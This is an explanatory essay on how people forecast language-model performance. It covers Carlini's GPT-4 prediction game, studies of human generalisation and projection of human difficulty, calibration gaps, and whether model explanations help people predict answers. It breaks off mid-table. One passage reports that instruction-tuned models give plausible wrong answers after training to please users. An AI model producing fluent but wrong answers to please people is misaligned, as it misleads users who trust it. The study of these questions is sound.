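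Players were far more surprised when GPT-4 got the easy-looking move wrong than when it produced the hard-looking web page. Their average loss was 2.219 on the move and 0.834 on the web page, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 11% that GPT-4 would get the move wrong and 43% that it would produce a working page.

Many players probably judged the two questions by how hard they would find them. Anyone who has played tic-tac-toe can see the right move at a glance, while someone who can't program would need to study for weeks to write the page. But programmers have published a great many tic-tac-toe programs, so GPT-4's training text probably contained many programs similar to the answer, whereas to find the move it had to work out the position on a board from a string of characters. AI Weirdness' *optimum tic tac toe* describes several games against ChatGPT, which lost them all,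 partly because it lost track of which moves had already been made. In one exchange, ChatGPT wrote that X could not win when X needed only one more square in the middle row. A player who had tried a game or two of tic-tac-toe against ChatGPT would have had good reason to doubt that GPT-4 could find the move.

Other information that players might have had was less useful. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that a model's average score on a benchmark is little help in predicting how it will do on a single question. In their example, DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but someone who knows this still can't make an informed estimate for one problem, even if they know that the problem is very easy. Similarly, reading that GPT-4 did well on school and university exams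 would not have helped a player much in predicting how it would do on a single question.

The average loss on the capital of France question was 0.118, which corresponds to a probability of 89%. Almost everyone was probably nearly certain that GPT-4 would answer correctly, and a few people entered 0, perhaps by mistake or to see what would happen. Hardly anyone can have thought it had an 11% chance of missing that question. The game seems to limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, since those probabilities produce the largest and smallest losses in the July copy, 6.908 and 0.001. If 1.7% of players were at the lower limit and everyone else entered 99.9%, the average loss would be 0.118.

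The question with the worst average is one that Carlini lists as "ASCII hello", which probably involved the word "hello" drawn in typed characters. Players may have overrated GPT-4 here, as they did with the wrong tic-tac-toe move, or underrated it, because log loss is equally high for a confident wrong prediction in either direction. For most questions, readers can't tell from the title which mistake players made, so they can't tell from the table whether people generally expected too much of GPT-4 or too little.

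### Better than chance and worse than a coin

Zhou and colleagues say Carlini found that people are only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance, which seems to contradict these scores. They give no figure, but if they mean how often players favoured the right outcome, the statement is compatible with a loss twice as high as a coin flip's. Suppose a player favours the right outcome on 55% of the questions and states the same confidence every time.

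| Confidence in the favoured outcome | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.688 |
| 60% | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.847 |
| 95% | 1.376 |
| 99% | 2.078 |

This player's average loss is slightly lower than the coin's at 55%, equal to it at 60%, and nearly the same as that of Carlini's players at 95%.

However, the average loss isn't enough to confirm that players were right about 55% of the time. If every forecast had been at one of the two limits, players could have been right 80% of the time and still averaged 1.40. The averages for single questions are just as hard to interpret. In an extreme case, a third of the players at the wrong limit could have produced the loss of 2.219 on the tic-tac-toe move, even if the rest were sure of the right outcome. If everyone had instead been 95% confident in one outcome or the other, about three quarters of them would have had to be wrong to produce the same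 loss.

The players' average loss is also not the same as the loss of their average forecast. If half of them say 95% and half say 5%, their average loss is 1.52 whatever GPT-4 does, but their average forecast is 50%, which has a loss of 0.693. Averaging the players' forecasts on each question would have given a loss no higher than their average loss, and possibly much lower on questions where they disagreed.

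Each of the two saved copies also contains one player's scores. The player in the July copy favoured the right outcome on 15 of the 28 questions, gave the favoured outcome an average probability of 83%, and had an average loss of 1.23. On 13 questions this player chose the most extreme probability allowed, and was right on ten of them (77%). The three misses (Happy Birthday, Base-64 encoded Python and US state population) account for 60% of the player's total loss. If the player had given the favoured outcome a probability of 77% on those 13 questions, the average loss across all 28 would have been 0.74.

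The player in the March copy got only 14 questions right, the number expected from guessing, but had a much lower average loss of 0.85. This player was also too confident, giving the favoured outcome a 74% chance on average, but never gave the actual outcome much less than a 10% chance. In Carlini's game, avoiding a few very bad forecasts improved the score far more than getting one more question right.

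Both players did better than the average of 1.40. Two players are too few to generalize from, but we would expect this result if a minority of reckless players had pulled the average up. If a quarter of all players had entered only 0 and 1 and been right half the time, the other three quarters would have averaged 0.72, which is barely worse than always answering 50%. The median player's loss would help settle this, but it isn't on Carlini's page. The page has a sentence on the share of players who did worse than a constant 50%, but the number is blank in both copies.

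### Chance, trick questions and confidence

Randomness in GPT-4's answers can't explain an average above 0.693, because a forecaster can avoid doing worse than 0.693 by always forecasting 50%, however random the model is.

The choice of questions also explains only part of the loss. Carlini seems to have wanted surprising ones, since he asks players on his results page to send in questions that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4". Such questions can easily make a sensible player wrong half the time or more, but they don't force anyone to answer with 95% confidence. The part of the loss above 0.693 comes from confidence that the players could have withheld, so the game is much better evidence that some of them were overconfident than of how little they knew about GPT-4.

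Players who were used to seeing GPT-4 get ordinary questions right could not have known at the start that these were different, which excuses their early misses. But after every question, they saw how GPT-4 had done. By the tenth, most must have had some evidence that their judgement was unreliable on this set, and they could have moved their forecasts towards 50%.

Players don't seem to have become more cautious as the game went on. Carlini's table probably follows the order of play, since both begin with the question about the capital of France. The average loss is 1.29 on the first 14 questions and 1.51 on the last 14. But the later questions may have been harder, in which case players could have become more cautious and still had higher losses. Only the individual forecasts would show whether they did.

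The averages also may not represent the general public. The players chose to take part, and people who visit a security researcher's website probably know more about language models than most people do. They also risked only a bad score by entering 0 or 1. Some may have played twice, already knowing the answers. Randomly chosen members of the public might be less accurate than Carlini's players but also less confident, so their log loss could be higher or lower.

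### Later games

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the game with a newer model. Carlini (2024) then turned to forecasting the progress of the whole field in *You should forecast the future of AI*. His reason was similar. Many people he speaks with are very confident about where AI is going, and he thinks they would have been just as confident five years earlier.

The closest successor is Recall Predict, a public game about GPT-5 that people played before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Players predicted how GPT-5 would compare with 50 other models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5, at a range of skills. Recall, the company behind the game, reports in *Model Arena* (2025) that 158,175 players made 7.8 million predictions, or about 49 each. One skill was obeying an instruction not to use em dashes. Most players expected GPT-5 to do this better than earlier models, and Recall reports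 that predictions were correct 72.3% of the time.

That is far better than chance, but a simple rule might have done as well. If GPT-5 followed the instruction better than 36 of the 50 models it was compared with, someone who always picked the newest model would be right 72% of the time without knowing anything about how models use em dashes. The percentage of correct picks also can't show whether players were overconfident, which was the main problem in Carlini's game. Recall's players also compared whole models instead of forecasting single answers.

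## How people infer from a few answers what a model can do

Players of Carlini's game could use GPT-4's result on each question to forecast how it would do on the next. Chatbot users similarly judge from one task how a chatbot will do on another. Someone who has seen a chatbot write a good covering letter may have to decide, from that letter alone, whether to let it check a tax return.

People often infer what someone can do from a few things they have seen that person do. In an example from MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, you might expect a friend who keeps correcting people's grammar to be good at constructing sentences too, even if you have never asked. That guess is usually safe because the two skills tend to go together in people, but they need not in a language model. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* raised the same concern in 2020 about programs that classify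 images, whose mistakes look strange to users who expect them to work like human intelligence.

### The human generalisation function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this habit into mathematical form. Let $b(x \mid f)$ be the probability a person gives to model $f$ answering question $x$ correctly. The person then sees how the model answered another question, $x'$, and may revise the forecast to $b(x \mid x', f)$. The human generalisation function is the rule that produces the revised forecast, and the change is

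$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

They measured these changes in an online survey. Respondents gave the probability that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave the probability again. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and ranged from law and literature to keeping track of football players who swap positions.

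In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs didn't change people's forecasts. People learn little about whether a model can do arithmetic, for instance, from its correct answer about a television sitcom. To avoid using most of the survey on such pairs, Vafa and his co-authors trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change forecasts. They drew most of the next batch from its top predictions, retrained it on the results, and went through seven stages in this way, collecting 18,972 examples. These contain far more changes of mind than random pairs would, so they can't show how often people generalise in everyday use.

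BERT then predicted, for 492 new pairs, whether most respondents would change their forecast. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the model's first answer was right and 0.69 for one that also used whether both questions came from the same task. People's inferences therefore follow patterns that a program can find in the text of the questions. Much of the variation remains unexplained, though. BERT's log loss was 0.593, and always forecasting 43%, the actual rate of change in the test set, would have given 0.683.

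One of these patterns is that wrong answers affect people's forecasts more than right ones. For randomly chosen pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would revise their forecast after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question seems to matter too. In one example, BERT's predictions imply that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely change people's confidence that the model could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would. One respondent who revised a forecast wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

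People's inferences can follow a pattern and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, an openly available model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but then failed a plain arithmetic question. It also correctly answered what Hume based morality on, but failed a question about whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong. In both cases, respondents who saw the correct first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

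Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller survey on school chemistry and logic puzzles, in which respondents knew that an answer came from either a person or an AI system but not which. Their forecasts were better calibrated for people. People answered correctly more often when respondents were more confident that they would, but this relationship was much less clear for language models. Respondents had little basis for treating the two differently, so they probably applied one rule to both, and it worked better for people. However, the human answers came from only 15 test-takers and the survey covered only two subjects, so the result may not generalize.

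### How a better model can do worse

If people choose which questions to give a model, a wrong belief about its abilities can cancel out an improvement in them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that do mathematics. To add numbers to their example, suppose an engineer has 100 problems: 40 in arithmetic, 30 in single-variable calculus and 30 in multivariable calculus, which is normally taught later. Model A can do only the arithmetic, while Model B can also do the multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every problem and would score 70% on the whole set, compared with 40% for A.

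The engineer tries both models on a few problems. She sees A fail at calculus and gives it only the arithmetic, so it gets all 40 of its problems right. She sees B solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can solve all 100 of her problems, and gives it all of them. B gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If each correct answer is worth £1, which model earns her more depends on how much each mistake costs.

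| Cost of a wrong answer | Chance of success that justifies using a model | Value of A's work | Value of B's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 33% | £40 | £55 |
| £1 | 50% | £40 | £40 |
| £9 | 90% | £40 | −£200 |

If a mistake costs $c$ pounds, it pays to use a model only if its chance of being right is at least $c/(1+c)$, which gives the second column. An engineer who knew exactly what B could do would give it 70 problems and gain £70 however much mistakes cost. The engineer in the example loses money because she assumed that anyone who can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, which is a very good assumption about students but not about B.

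To look for the same reversal in real models, Vafa and his co-authors put benchmark questions to eight of them and used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the estimated belief, each case scores

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The weight $\alpha$ corresponds to the cost in the table, so an $\alpha$ of 9 represents a user who wants a 90% chance of success. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that beliefs match the model's performance better. At a 50% threshold, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came last with 0.466. GPT-4 still came first at 90%, but at 99% it came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

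The change of order is striking, but the difference in scores is very small. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers determine almost the whole score, so the two results imply that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher. The score also isn't proper, because a forecaster gets the highest score by rounding every belief to 0 or 1. The reversal doesn't depend on that flaw, since the paper also reports a weighted log loss that put GPT-4 first at 95% and last at 99%, but it appears only for extremely cautious users.

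The beliefs were also BERT's estimates, and no respondent delegated any work to a model. The results are good evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically lead to better-placed trust, but weak evidence that anyone would have been better off using Alpaca. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the ranking doesn't cover current ones.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

A large part of what people carry over from humans to models is their sense of which questions are hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their account, people think of ability as a single quantity and expect anyone, or anything, with more of it to do better on every task. They also judge how hard a task is for an AI partly by how hard it is for people:

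$$\tilde\delta^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

Here $\delta^{H}$ is the task's difficulty for humans, $\delta^{A}$ is its true difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Projection makes some evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. If the student fails an easy problem, the probability that she is strong drops from 50% to about 5%. If she fails a hard one, it drops only to 33%. Solving an easy problem raises the probability to 55%, and solving a hard one raises it to 75%. These inferences are correct for students, but if a model fails a fifth of all problems regardless of difficulty, its failure on an easy problem is no more informative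 than its failure on a hard one.

In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult they recruited online. It failed about as often on problems that nearly everyone solved as on those that most people got wrong.

They then paid 911 people to forecast whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others to forecast whether a randomly chosen person had. The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to the true figure, but forecasts ranged from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, forecasts for ChatGPT fell by about 3.2 points, half as much as forecasts for a person did. Participants thus overestimated ChatGPT on easy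 problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The slope may be smaller because participants pictured ChatGPT as somebody who is very good at mathematics, and not because they projected only halfway. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people made forecasts with almost the same slope and level as the forecasts for ChatGPT.

Relying on how hard a problem seemed made the average forecasts only slightly less accurate. A constant forecast of 80% would have earned a Brier score of about 0.16 on these problems, while the average forecasts would have scored about 0.17 on the easiest problems and 0.18 on the hardest. Individual forecasts were more extreme, and 43% of them were exactly 100%, though the model failed nearly one problem in five. Participants also had to solve each problem themselves before forecasting, which may have encouraged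 them to rely on how hard they had just found it.

In another part of the experiment, participants saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and then revised their forecast for a different, hard one. As the student example suggests, a success raised their forecasts more when the problem was harder, by about 13 points more for a problem 80 points harder. Difficulty mattered less for failures, with a failure on a problem 70 points harder lowering forecasts by about five points less.

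People also react to how human a mistake looks, even when difficulty plays no role. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. In their illustration, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while a reply about the best baby food is baffling. Of the parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw baffling ones. Later use differed in the same direction, but only about 15 parents in the first group and six in the second used the chatbot.

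The difficulty people expect is still a fair guide in general to how well a model will do. In the *Nature* study *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They asked people how hard they expected such questions to be and placed every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. The models' accuracy fell clearly as expected difficulty rose, except for BLOOM models on addition.

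The two results conflict less than they seem to. The school problems were all short, with a choice of four or five answers, while the *Nature* questions included sums of one to 100 digits. Over such a wide range, difficulty for humans and difficulty for models can rise together even if the two are unrelated within a narrow part of it. A forecaster can safely expect a model to do worse on 100-digit sums than on two-digit ones, but ranking exam questions by how hard they look may not predict which ones the model will get wrong.

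According to Zhou and colleagues, people can't safely assume that a model will get the easy questions right. They give the example of a model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fails when a user types "Add 3913 and 92". No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty on any of the five kinds of question. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, though it was nearly perfect on the easier science questions. A user who noticed the improvement on hard questions and inferred that GPT-4 would reliably answer the easy ones would have been wrong about most of these tasks.

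All 32 models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, as many current ones do. The exact error rates are therefore out of date. The findings about people may be less outdated, but they are probably outdated to some extent too, since many of the participants in 2023 had little experience with chatbots.

### Confidence after reading the answer

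Forecasters are often too confident that a model's answer is correct even when they have seen the answer, which should make it easier to judge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. It compared their confidence with the model's own using expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

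People's confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident, and the models were also overconfident, but less so. In a summary from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls the difference in calibration the calibration gap. He also describes a discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

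These gaps matter for forecasting because they show that part of people's error was avoidable. The model's confidence contained information about whether its answers were right, but its usual explanations didn't convey this. According to Steyvers, changing the explanations can narrow both gaps.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked people to check models' outputs. Participants could mark an output as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or say they were unsure, and they often marked wrong answers as correct. They made this mistake rarely enough to be safe only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can check a proposed word against the letters. Participants knew which questions were hard, but they weren't suspicious enough of the answers to make up for the models' higher error rate on those questions.

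The models' errors had also become harder to spot. Early versions often produced something that wasn't an answer. Later versions, which developers had trained to follow instructions and please users, gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who have learned to treat a fluent, relevant reply as a sign of competence are less likely to notice these errors.

### Whether people learn with experience

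An obvious objection to these experiments is that they test people who have too little experience with language models. Vafa's respondents saw one answer before revising a forecast, whereas a regular chatbot user has seen hundreds. Vafa and his co-authors accept that people's generalisations may change as they come to understand language models better, and recommend repeating the survey over time.

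Dreyfuss and Raux tested this reply by giving participants feedback over 60 rounds. In each round, participants gave a mathematics problem to either a person or an AI, then learned whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the half that were easy for them and 23% of the half that were hard, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, participants had to choose a policy for 20 further problems.

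More participants learned to use the AI selectively when it was presented as less human. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was a "black box". After the same 60 rounds, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Most people in both groups had learned to use the AI selectively, with 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group choosing the best policy.

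In an earlier run with 309 participants, the black-box presentation also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second run because they had found signs that participants misjudged which problems were hard for people. The labels were a reasonable fix, but users outside a laboratory don't get them.

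It is also unclear how much of the remaining error was due to projection. On the easy problems, people beat the AI by only 12 percentage points. A participant who gave 15 of those problems to each would, by chance, see the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time. Some participants who gave everything to Morgan may therefore have drawn a sensible conclusion from unlucky results. But chance can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, because both faced the same odds.

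Older evidence also suggests that people learn slowly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and that they never formed a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses. Carlini's players did no better in the second half of his game, though the later questions may have been harder. In the experiments described in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, some 500 people did tasks with AI and overestimated how well they had done. This evidence is less direct, because someone could misjudge their own results and still forecast the model well.

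People can learn a pattern quickly from examples when they already have a concept for it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested this with 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Some of the algorithms used a language model. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher.

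The paper proposes that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions. People must already recognise the concept the algorithm uses, the concept must form a single coherent idea, and people must apply it the same way the algorithm does. Participants were most accurate with algorithms that met all three conditions, including complex ones. If an algorithm failed any one condition, their accuracy was close to random guessing, even when the algorithm only counted certain words.

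This is good news for some uses of language models. If a company instructs a model to decide whether posts are about politics, most people could forecast most of its decisions, however large the model is, because they would make the same ones. Popowski and colleagues give a very similar example.

It carries over less well to forecasts of whether a chatbot will answer correctly. A ranking algorithm applies one rule to every post, and participants had only two outcomes to choose between. No single rule covers a chatbot's successes in law, anagrams and arithmetic. The closest people have is the idea that hard questions cause more mistakes. It is familiar and simple, so it meets the first two conditions, but it failed the third in the mathematics experiment because the problems people found hard were not the ones ChatGPT got wrong. More practice with the same idea wouldn't have helped those forecasters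 much. They would have needed to consider something else, such as how closely a problem resembles the model's training text, and users rarely know what that text contains.

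## Predicting what a model will say, with and without its explanation

People who can't tell which questions a chatbot will get wrong can still ask it to explain one answer and use the explanation to forecast the next. They are forecasting what the chatbot will say, whether or not the answer is correct.

An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets people infer the model's outputs on related inputs they haven't seen it answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure for explanations that models write in ordinary language. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked whether dolphins swim and answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. Someone who reads this would expect the model to answer yes about starfish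 too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is the right answer (starfish crawl).

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which the model gives the answer a reader would infer from the explanation. Generality is how varied those questions are. Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-up questions that the explanation settles, $h(x')$ the answer a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Then

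$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'')$$

where $\alpha$ measures the similarity of two different questions in the set. Here are two explanations that an imaginary model might give for its answer about dolphins.

| Explanation | Follow-up questions it settles | Reader expects | Model answers | Precision |
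|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aquatic animals swim | Tuna, seals, starfish, coral | Yes to all | Yes, yes, no, no | 50% |
| All whales and dolphins swim | Orcas, belugas | Yes to both | Yes, yes | 100% |

The first explanation covers more animals but is wrong about half of them, while the second is reliable but gives the reader very little information. Neither covers horses, so a question about horses would not count towards either score.

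Generality depends a good deal on how one measures similarity. "Do tuna swim?" and "Do seals swim?" share one of their three content words, and so do the questions about orcas and belugas. Word overlap therefore gives both explanations a generality of 0.67, although the first covers a wider range of animals. Chen and colleagues also used a measure that compares the meanings of whole questions, which should do better in cases like this.

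It can also be unclear which other answers an explanation lets people predict. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others pointed out that the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if it followed logically from the explanation, using common knowledge to fill any gaps. Annotators also had to pass an 11-question exam. Even so, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

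The questions came from StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81 to 84% for GPT-4's. As a check, Chen and colleagues made the models defend the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a very bad explanation.

People can't easily tell from reading an explanation whether it will mislead them about the model's other answers. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but it said the opposite. Across the test, the correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it was about 0.02. Training a model to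 write explanations that people like may therefore not help people predict its answers.

Chen and colleagues found a precision of 80%, but didn't test how well people would have predicted the same answers without an explanation. On average, the two models answered 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If they were about as accurate on the follow-up questions, someone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answers would have predicted about 76% of the models' answers. The 80% also covers only the questions that annotators thought the explanation settled, which were 53 to 59% of those that language models had written for the test.

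### A test with 28 people

Hong and Roth made the missing comparison in January 2026 by asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, first without an explanation and then with one. The volunteers were university students, and 18 used language models frequently.

GPT-4 answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants then had to predict whether it would say the Oscars could replace the pins if someone gave them the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In the second phase, participants also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Besides the Oscars' shape and weight, the explanation mentioned that the game would probably damage them, which the follow-up question didn't address.

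Hong and Roth made the follow-up questions in seven ways and scored 100 questions of each type. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how often a forecaster would have been right by always predicting that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Always predict the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a word of degree, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | 60% |
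| Replaces the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | 65% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Reverses a condition, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| All types | 61.4% | 63.4% | 54% |

Without explanations, participants clearly did better than chance, since the standard error for 700 forecasts is about two percentage points. They also did better than the rule of repeating the first answer, but this comparison is less certain because the rates in the last column seem to come from the full question sets. The rule may have worked better or worse on the questions participants saw. Many participants said they used this rule when the two questions were nearly the same, so it may explain part of their success on the easier types.

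A more demanding baseline is to predict that the model will give the correct answer to every follow-up question. If GPT-4 got about three quarters of these questions right, as the models in Chen's study did on the original questions, a participant could have scored about 75% by looking up the answers in an encyclopedia, well above the group's 61%.

The most interesting result is the 36% accuracy on reversed conditions, since guessing on a yes-or-no question should get about half right. A score this low suggests that participants expected a particular answer and were usually wrong. In the full question set, GPT-4's answer changed in 53% of these cases, so always predicting a change or always predicting no change would have done better than the participants. A reader of the Oscars question probably expects a yes, since the new condition removes the obvious obstacle. GPT-4 often seems not to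 have given the answer that people thought the new condition required.

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. If Hong and Roth had used only the first three question types in the table, they would have reported that people predict GPT-4 with 78% accuracy. With only the last two, they would have reported 41%.

### More confidence, almost the same accuracy

Accuracy was two points higher with explanations, or about 14 more correct forecasts out of 700. That gain would be more than twice its standard error only if fewer than about 50 forecasts had changed, counting both those that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. Participants saw the explanations only in the second phase, after they had practised the task, so a group that did the second phase without explanations might also have improved by two points.

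The average confidence rating rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale where 3 means "moderately confident", 4 "confident" and 5 "very confident". Such a rise can worsen log loss even when accuracy improves. Suppose the first average meant 65% confidence and the second 85%. Without the explanations, a forecaster who was right 61.4% of the time at 65% confidence would have a log loss of 0.670, slightly better than the coin's 0.693. With them, the forecaster would be right 63.4% of the time at 85% confidence, and the loss would be 0.797, worse than the coin's.

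Participants who read an explanation may have given higher ratings partly because they had more to reason about, and not because they thought their forecasts were more likely to be correct. Hong and Roth asked them how confident they were that they could reason about the answer of GPT-4, which the instructions called a "robot", and told them to choose the lowest rating if they had nothing to go on. Still, someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot could easily confuse having more to reason about with being more likely to predict its answer correctly.

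Participants' short notes show when explanations worked. In one case, GPT-4 had explained that certain programmes give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. When then asked to predict GPT-4's answer on how many American students are guaranteed a school lunch, the participant inferred that it would say few are. The explanation helped because its criterion, eligibility, also applied to the follow-up question.

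In other cases, the explanation didn't cover what had changed. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" and couldn't tell what the robot would say when a condition changed. Explanations could also turn a correct forecast into a wrong one. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the robot would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

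### Programs that read the same explanations

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. Unlike the participants, the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted a refusal as a wrong forecast. Under this scoring, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations seemed to help a great deal, raising the share of correct forecasts by 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 16 for GPT-4.1, averaged over the seven question types. The last column below shows what the scores would be if a coin flip had replaced every refusal.

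| Forecaster | Questions attempted | Correct, with refusals counted as wrong | Correct when attempted | Correct, with a coin for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% → 85% | 44% → 74% | 84% → 87% | 68% → 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 81% | 54% → 70% | 84% → 86% | 72% → 79% |
| People | 100% → 100% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% |

Most of the programs' improvement came from attempting more questions. Their accuracy on the questions they attempted barely changed, and if each refusal is replaced with a coin flip, the gains shrink to 13 and 7 points. Explanations therefore made both programs and people more willing to commit themselves. For the programs this was justified, because their extra forecasts were about as accurate as their earlier ones. But if Hong and Roth had required the programs to guess, as they required people to, the programs might have got many of those questions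 right without an explanation.

Even without explanations, GPT-4.1 with a coin flip for refusals would have scored 72%, compared with 61% for people. This suggests that people missed something predictable in GPT-4's answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the programs' scores come from a larger set of questions. GPT-4.1 also comes from the same company as GPT-4 and has probably read much of the same text, so it may have forecast GPT-4's answers largely by working out what its own would be.

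People and programs made quite different forecasts. On the questions that both answered, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators had passed an exam and were applying a fixed rule about what follows from what. Programs may be good substitutes for people applying such a rule but poor ones for people guessing what a model will say. Results from programs alone, which make up most of this literature, therefore can't show how much an explanation helps a human reader.

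Explanations do seem to help programs in one way. Given GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1 was less likely to predict that the model would repeat a wrong first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the share of forecasts that repeated it fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on questions that language models had written freely, and by 1 to 15 points on the other types.

### What a useful explanation contains

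In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions, with each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of three small open-weight models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct forecasts, in percentage points |
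|---|---|
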